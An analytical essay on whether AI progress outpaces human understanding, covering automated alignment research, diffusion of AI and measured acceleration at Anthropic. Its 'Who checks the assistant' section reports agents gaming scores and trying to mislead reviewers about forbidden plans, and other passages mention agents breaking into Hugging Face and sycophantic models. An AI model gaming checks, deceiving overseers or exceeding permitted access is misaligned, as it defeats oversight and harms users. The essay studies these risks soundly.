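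But a trial with users finds a fault only after it has affected somebody. That is tolerable if the fault is a wrong recipe, but much less so if it helps someone make a weapon. Somebody also has to notice the fault. A crash is obvious, but users may well enjoy flattering answers, such as those from the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew. Some harm also comes before any release. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so no trial with users could have revealed the danger beforehand.

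In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that learning by trial and error can work for the most dangerous faults. They accept that it has worked in most of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, and gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm. Nobody can safely put a very advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. If the developer's assessment is too optimistic, the system may be in use before anyone finds the error.

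This objection concerns future systems more than present ones. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their reasoning or their deception is obvious. Under those conditions, developers can learn a lot from gradual release. That approach depends on each step being small enough that one model's faults are a guide to the next one's. Altman wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefit and risk might shift and force OpenAI to change its plans.

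### Improving together

The remaining hope is that AI will help people understand AI. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers stop aiming for systems that improve themselves on their own and instead build systems that are good at doing research with people.

AI's coding ability rose quickly once companies built tests and training data for it, so Weston and Foerster want to do the same for research collaboration. People and AI would choose problems together, design and run the experiments, analyse the errors, and write up the results. The aim is better research rather than more papers. People and AI should also improve each other, so that human knowledge grows with each cycle.

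Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be faster and safer than full automation. Their reasons are that people and AI are currently good at different things, and that past advances took human researchers much effort and many dead ends. One hope is that a system with superhuman skill in machine learning theory could help produce provably safe AI.

The paper contains no experiment, and its forecast creates a problem for the proposal. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and a successful collaboration to end in a system that can improve itself. They do not explain how the human partners keep up until then, and partners who understand a little less of the project every month would stop directing it even if they still took part.

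### Ten faults and 28 researchers

An experiment from August 2026 went further towards automation and produced results that people can examine. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking, concealed uncertainty, and susceptibility to jailbreak and prompt injection attacks.

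For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents shared their findings and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

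The score for each benchmark *b* was the share of the available improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score<sub>*b*</sub> − baseline<sub>*b*</sub>) / (optimum<sub>*b*</sub> − baseline<sub>*b*</sub>)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 out of 1 during training has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five such benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean across them. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored 0 overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

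According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The improvement carried over to a benchmark new to the agents for all ten faults, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. It also mostly held in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers for 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked in AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the ten faults, and had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

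Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not see its results and revise it, while the agents spent most of their time doing just that. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided damaging the model's other abilities, so beating the humans there meant little. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better than these participants.

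Anthropic's chart for deception makes the agents' lead over humans look larger than it was. It compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as supporting a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

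They also tried something closer to what Anthropic might want in future. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of the company's usual safety training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is impressive, but the agents had optimised against Petri, which also supplied the final score, so it lacks the independent check that the main experiment had.

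An earlier trial had worked less well at full scale. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker "teacher" model. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak teaching normally loses. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 on its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement.

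This bears more on the response time in Sienicki and Sienicki's inequality than on understanding. The agents can shorten the time between measuring a fault and reducing it without explaining why the model had it. But they can't search for a remedy until somebody has noticed the fault and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues make the same point about new or rare faults. They also worry that faults that appear only over days of work will take many long experiments to study, and that safety might therefore improve more slowly than capability.

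### Who checks the assistant

The agents in both studies sometimes cheated. In April, one found that the most common answer to a mathematical problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. People had designed the score that rewarded this trick, but not the trick itself. In August, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

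Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did much of this checking for cheating in other copies' work, so the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the model could recognise in copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

Honest mistakes may be harder to deal with than cheating. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can verify success, from *fuzzy* tasks without clear criteria. The August study made its task crisp by fixing the benchmarks in advance. But somebody still has to judge whether good benchmark results mean a model is safe to release, and human judgment on such questions can be consistently wrong. Training on human approval then teaches an AI that does research to produce work that looks right to people, and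 the remaining errors are the ones people tend to miss.

Combining many results is also a problem because they may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions, and a reader who checks each paper separately may never notice them.

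Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train research AIs on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, or they could break a hard judgment into easier pieces for people to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither method yet works reliably for this purpose, and that the second still leaves the problem of combining the smaller judgments into an overall one.

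Checking the work also takes time. Anthropic suggested in April that checking experiments, rather than thinking of them, could become the main bottleneck in safety research. Chen and colleagues had their agents write papers partly so that people could verify the work. For one fault, the agents produced roughly 150 papers in at most two days of searching, and a person who spent an hour on each would need nearly four working weeks. Reading only the winning paper would take an hour, but the reader would then have to trust the agents' account of the rest.

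## The case that large-scale change stays slow

The other main reply to the argument is that even if models improve faster than anyone can understand them, society changes only as fast as people and institutions adopt them, which leaves time to learn. A developer can release a new model within weeks of collecting its latest training data, but a hospital that wants to use one for diagnosis has to test it on its own patients, retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and perhaps wait for a regulator.

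The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

### Where the time goes

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a breakthrough in methods can take a long time to reach widespread use.

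Systems that learn from their own experience can improve at different speeds. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades, because the cars had to make mistakes to learn from, some of them on real roads.

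Products can also fail in real use in ways that testing missed. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicted sepsis well in historical records, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but it didn't help doctors who did not yet suspect it. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about new tools, and regulators require them to be cautious.

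At the adoption stage, many people can use a product without using it much. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The researchers estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This is consistent with AI making people 25% more productive while they use it, since each end of the estimate is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours. For the whole economy to gain much, people would have to use AI for many more hours or get much more out of each one.

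The last stage is slow partly because speeding up one step leaves the others as they were. Engineers call the relevant formula Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. If AI designs it 100 times faster, the design takes about a week, but the drug still takes just over eight years to reach patients. The whole process is only about 1.25 times faster, and even instant design would barely shorten it further.

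Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a similar point about the atomic bomb in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. (Cost is a rough guide to importance, of course. The plants would have been useless without the physicists.)

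### What the delay is for

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that a long series of decisions separates development from deployment. At each one, somebody can test the product, restrict it or decline to buy it. Society therefore doesn't need to keep up with progress in the laboratory, and they think this would remain true even if AI began to improve its own design.

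The guide describes social effects as less predictable than technical progress, and says that those of AI over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if nobody invents anything more. It acknowledges that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept much of the argument's conclusion, including its claim about foresight, but they disagree about what to do. They recommend that institutions prepare to notice surprises and recover from them.

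Financial regulators have already learned in this way. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Because they acted after the crash, the example only supports learning from harm that people can repair.

They also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

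### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879, and cities had generating stations within a few years. But by the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on his work.

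In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them as close to the engine as possible. The first owners to electrify usually kept this arrangement. They used a system called *group drive*, in which each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked.

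The larger gains came from *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In the three decades before 1919, growth in manufacturing output exceeded growth in the labour and capital used to produce it by less than 1% a year. In the 1920s the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

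Owners had waited partly because their old factories still worked and knocking them down did not pay. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from small ones. But David and Wright warn against crediting the whole surge to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to get more from each worker.

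Forty years is probably too long a forecast for when AI will matter. A firm can start using a new model through the computers it already owns, without waiting for cheaper power or a new building. A good model may also be able to advise the firm on how to reorganize, which motors couldn't do for factory owners. The guide says that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but argues that getting access was never what made diffusion slow.

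The long history of electrification is also less reassuring than it seems. Factories changed little for a generation and then a great deal within ten years. Someone looking at the productivity figures in 1915 could reasonably have concluded that electricity was a disappointment, and would have been poorly prepared for the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts slow growth in the early figures for AI, but slow early growth doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

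### What the early figures show

Surveys can make the spread of AI look faster than it is. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but according to the guide, this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

ChatGPT's users were also slow to take up reasoning models. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released them, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. This fits the guide's point that having access to a product is different from using it, but it also means a design change can sometimes remove a delay quickly.

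Even if AI use spreads steadily, it can take years to reach most firms. Suppose the share of firms using AI grows from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The rate may well not be constant, though, since the spread of a technology often speeds up in the middle. A survey would overstate how much had changed inside firms if it counted a firm as a user because someone there occasionally wrote an email with a chatbot.

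Even in software, where AI should spread most easily because programmers like new tools and their product needs no factory, code that passes a test is not always code that anyone wants to use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Notes* (2026) that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the changes with which recent AI agents passed a well-known coding benchmark.

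Under Amdahl's law, a large gain in coding speed could produce only a modest gain in finished software. Suppose AI lets a company write code 2.8 times as fast. If coding accounts for 36% of the work behind a release, and nothing else gets faster, the company can produce only 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3, times as many releases. The rest of the work is deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. The gain is smaller still if programmers use AI to write more code per release, or code that nobody needs.

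### Whether discoveries have sped up

Usage figures might miss an acceleration that begins in research. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to gather and analyse public records of discoveries, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. They checked the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

The rise was steepest in computer security. The table shows newly disclosed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could use, in four sets of widely used software. The last column scales the part-year 2026 figure up to a full year.

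| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36, to 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39, to 5 August | 10.9 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342, to 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, to 11 August | 2.5 times |

Most of the extra vulnerability disclosures for cURL and OpenSSL show some sign that AI was used. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's do, so either the finders often leave AI out of the credits or something else, such as more money spent on looking for flaws, explains part of the rise. Disclosures of serious flaws have generally increased less than those of minor ones.

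METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a submission need not contain a discovery. AI also helped solve three problems that were already on well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which it helped disprove in three or more dimensions. The case for acceleration has since become stronger. In August, METR still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open, and OpenAI now says it has solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

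The third group of records covers *optimisation*, such as making a chess program stronger or training a small language model in less time. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. Cunningham and Rush call this a puzzle, since researchers have reported impressive AI results on this kind of task. They suggest that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that models may suit some problems better than others, or that AI companies may keep their best improvements to themselves. If the last explanation is right, public records will understate progress in the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

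Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found even less change in ordinary academic papers. He counted figures, tables and theorems in preprints and found no increase per paper since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer either. The number of papers grew fastest in AI. His analysis dates from June 2026, so it could miss much of what the newest models have done, and a count of theorems doesn't measure whether they have become more important.

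These records mostly concern the first stage, invention. They suggest that even there AI has sped up work unevenly, with the largest gains where a computer or another expert can quickly check the answer. Mukunda expects the same pattern in medicine, where experiments on living patients take years to produce results, no matter how good the idea is.

### Where change has been fast

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven. According to the guide, such figures measure curiosity, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million. That was a fair criticism of charts that stopped after two months, but the growth from 200 million to 1.2 billion is harder to attribute to people trying the product once.

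More importantly, some effects on individuals don't depend on organisations adopting the technology, so they would not be delayed even if diffusion through firms took decades. A lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot tonight, without waiting for an employer to redesign a workflow. If one weekly user in 10,000 came to serious harm from flattering answers, that would be 120,000 people. This rate is hypothetical, but harm that rare could escape notice in a small trial and still be a large social problem.

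Jobs are a more disputed case. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that American employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to employment in less exposed jobs. This may count against slow diffusion, though employment of older workers in the exposed jobs was stable or growing.

Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Both changes would have hurt beginners even without ChatGPT. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm accounts for problems that affect the whole firm equally, but not for a fall in demand specifically for junior programmers. But a gap that lasts long after the rise in interest rates is harder to explain by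 that rise alone.

If AI is responsible, the finding shows a weakness in the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to rebuild his factory before he gained much from motors, but a manager who thinks a model might do a trainee's work can just not hire the trainee. Hiring can therefore fall before productivity rises, and it can fall even if the manager is wrong about the model.

Computer security is the clearest exception, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the labour market in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but thought cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify extraordinary government action. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied that they had never relied on slow diffusion to prevent misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt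 anything. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

They think defenders can often win. Automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download them, they became mainly defensive tools, because a system's owners can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can. People planning a biological attack still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can monitor.

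The early figures on attacks are mildly encouraging. The security company VulnCheck, which METR quotes, reported that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the smaller rise may only reflect that delay. Slow adoption is a danger for schools and small hospitals, because they take a long time to install security fixes and attackers can use new tools against their old software.

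The claim that risks arise only at deployment is also doubtful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer could adopt or refuse the system. The original essay also leaves out military AI, where one government can be both developer and user, and rivalry may push it to skip the caution that slows adoption in hospitals.

### What the delay protects against

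Slow diffusion protects against harms that require many organisations to change what they do. In the earlier invented example, a new generation of models came out every 4 months and took 10 months to assess. A hospital that replaces its model once a year can assess each one before the next replacement and ignore the models released in between. If a model turns out to be bad at diagnosis, the first few hospitals to use it can warn the rest. Mass unemployment through the reorganisation of whole industries would also develop slowly, and would probably be visible in surveys for years before it was complete.

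Slow adoption gives much less protection when one person or company can cause harm alone. Restricting access to the most capable models may delay an attacker, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models open to the public are at most a few months behind the frontier. A few months is a useful head start for repairing a browser but far too little time to replace the computers in every school.

A long delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare, and institutions that are slow to adopt AI are often slow to prepare for it too. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for security testing in hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and build early warning systems. But they also call the American government's record on such measures underwhelming, and blame decades of accumulated procedure.

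## Is development speeding up, and do people still drive it?

The faster models improve, the less time slow adoption gives people. Premise 1 of the argument is that the pace is high or rising because people never stop supplying the inputs. But development could be fast without speeding up, or it could be speeding up because AI has begun to do the work that people used to do.

### What people put in

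Records of computing power go back furthest. The computing power used to train the largest models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and its data-centre sales rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115 billion the year after. Sales are only a rough guide to the computing power sold, since each new generation of chip does more computing per dollar. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which buy many of these chips, raised their combined capital spending from about $250 billion in 2024 to over $400 billion in 2025.

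Some of the money comes from customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd adds up the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Growth in the total can speed up even if each company's growth rate stays the same. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

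The growth rate of expert work is harder to estimate because the companies that buy it rarely publish what they spend. Mercor's contractors and the billions spent on custom tests show only that the amount is large.

These inputs multiply every year, but that does not necessarily make progress speed up. Suppose computing power quadruples each year, and each quadrupling adds eight points to a model's score on some scale. The score then rises by the same eight points every year, even though people add far more computing power each time. For progress to speed up, the inputs have to multiply faster than before, or each multiplication has to raise the score by more.

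### Measuring the pace

To detect a change of pace, researchers need a scale that lasts longer than any one test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

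1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

and the computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50% on it, one with 160 scores 73% and one with 170 scores 88%. Between 190 and 200 the score moves only from 98% to 99%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the models, and harder ones have to take over. Because benchmarks overlap, a model does not need to take all of them to get a place on the scale.

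Epoch found that the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Researchers introduced those methods when AI could do little research, so this acceleration was probably mostly human work. It supports premise 1 without assuming recursive self-improvement.

The non-profit METR uses a different scale, the *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon for anyone who wants more reliability.

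METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as often as in the old estimate. Epoch's analysis of METR's benchmark found an acceleration of only 40%, in October 2024, so people can agree that growth sped up and still disagree about how much.

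The essay also gives a reason to expect the faster pace to end. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing budget. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows fourfold, it takes up nearly all of the budget after five years and can then grow no faster than the budget does. The essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

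Time horizons may not be able to show whether that slowdown has come, because the best models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A model that passes nearly every task might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate, since having five people work on one 40-hour task takes 200 paid hours.

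### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the pace has changed again comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October to prepare *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training computation, and benchmark results for unreleased models, along with forecasts for future models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens.

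METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect it to the public index, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. To measure acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

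That was METR's estimate for the period since October 2025. If it is right, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. How firm the figure is depends on what one lets vary:

| Estimate | Range | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) | Scatter in the scores under METR's main method |
| 1.9 times | 1.1 to 2.9 | Other reasonable ways to analyse them |
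| About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgment, including evidence it can't publish |

The middle row, from Bot Mutiny's summary, matters most for a sceptic, because a ratio of 1.1 means almost no change. Bot Mutiny also reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case part of its later rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case its scores are the better guide.

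The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's technical card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to these newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi points out that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks that interpretation no longer holds once the unreleased models are included.

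### Computing power or AI?

A jump like the one at Mythos might simply come from a bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, considers whether Anthropic used more computing power than its earlier trend would suggest, since leaked information described Mythos Preview as part of a new, larger class of model. If so, the pace would fall back as computing power returned to trend.

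METR, which could check this against internal figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power kept growing, but growth at the earlier rate would explain only the earlier pace of progress, so something else must have caused the speedup.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This finding is much weaker than the one about computing power. METR describes the share as substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic had an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

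Outsiders can't do much to settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take METR's word for the most important part, and METR says readers must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

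Several people who had expected little change revised their views. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written about AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises how Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automation by AI, rather than more computing power or some other input.

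METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this kind of risk, finding in a review that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR faulted for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

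According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. The company was less confident in this judgment than before because its models were starting to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains.

METR published its review of the August report in November, alongside the assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

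In the same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it. The figure of 1.9 is just short of two, but Anthropic's expected progress also counts under the policy. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers capabilities overall. Also, if 2023 to 2025 was a slow period for Anthropic, a fairer baseline would give a lower ratio. McCandlish promised that the company would provide an analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

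### What a twofold speed-up requires

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of development, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

She treats a model's overall capability as *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth rates add when quantities are multiplied, so if computing power grows at a rate *c* and algorithmic efficiency at a rate *a*, effective compute grows at *c* + *a*.

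Now let the total growth rate double while *c* stays the same. Algorithms have to supply everything else:

new algorithmic growth = 2(*c* + *a*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*

Dividing by the old rate *a* gives a speed-up of 2 + *c*/*a*. Algorithmic progress must therefore become three times as fast if the two sources used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if computing power used to contribute half as much as algorithms. This gives Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

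Researchers need more than time to think, since they also have to test their ideas on chips. Cotra assumes that labour *L* and experimental computing power *X* matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ *L*<sup>1/2</sup> *X*<sup>1/2</sup>

If experiments do not accelerate, the whole increase must come from *L*. Because its exponent is one half, tripling the result requires nine times the labour. A factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore requires a factor of 4 to 9 for labour.

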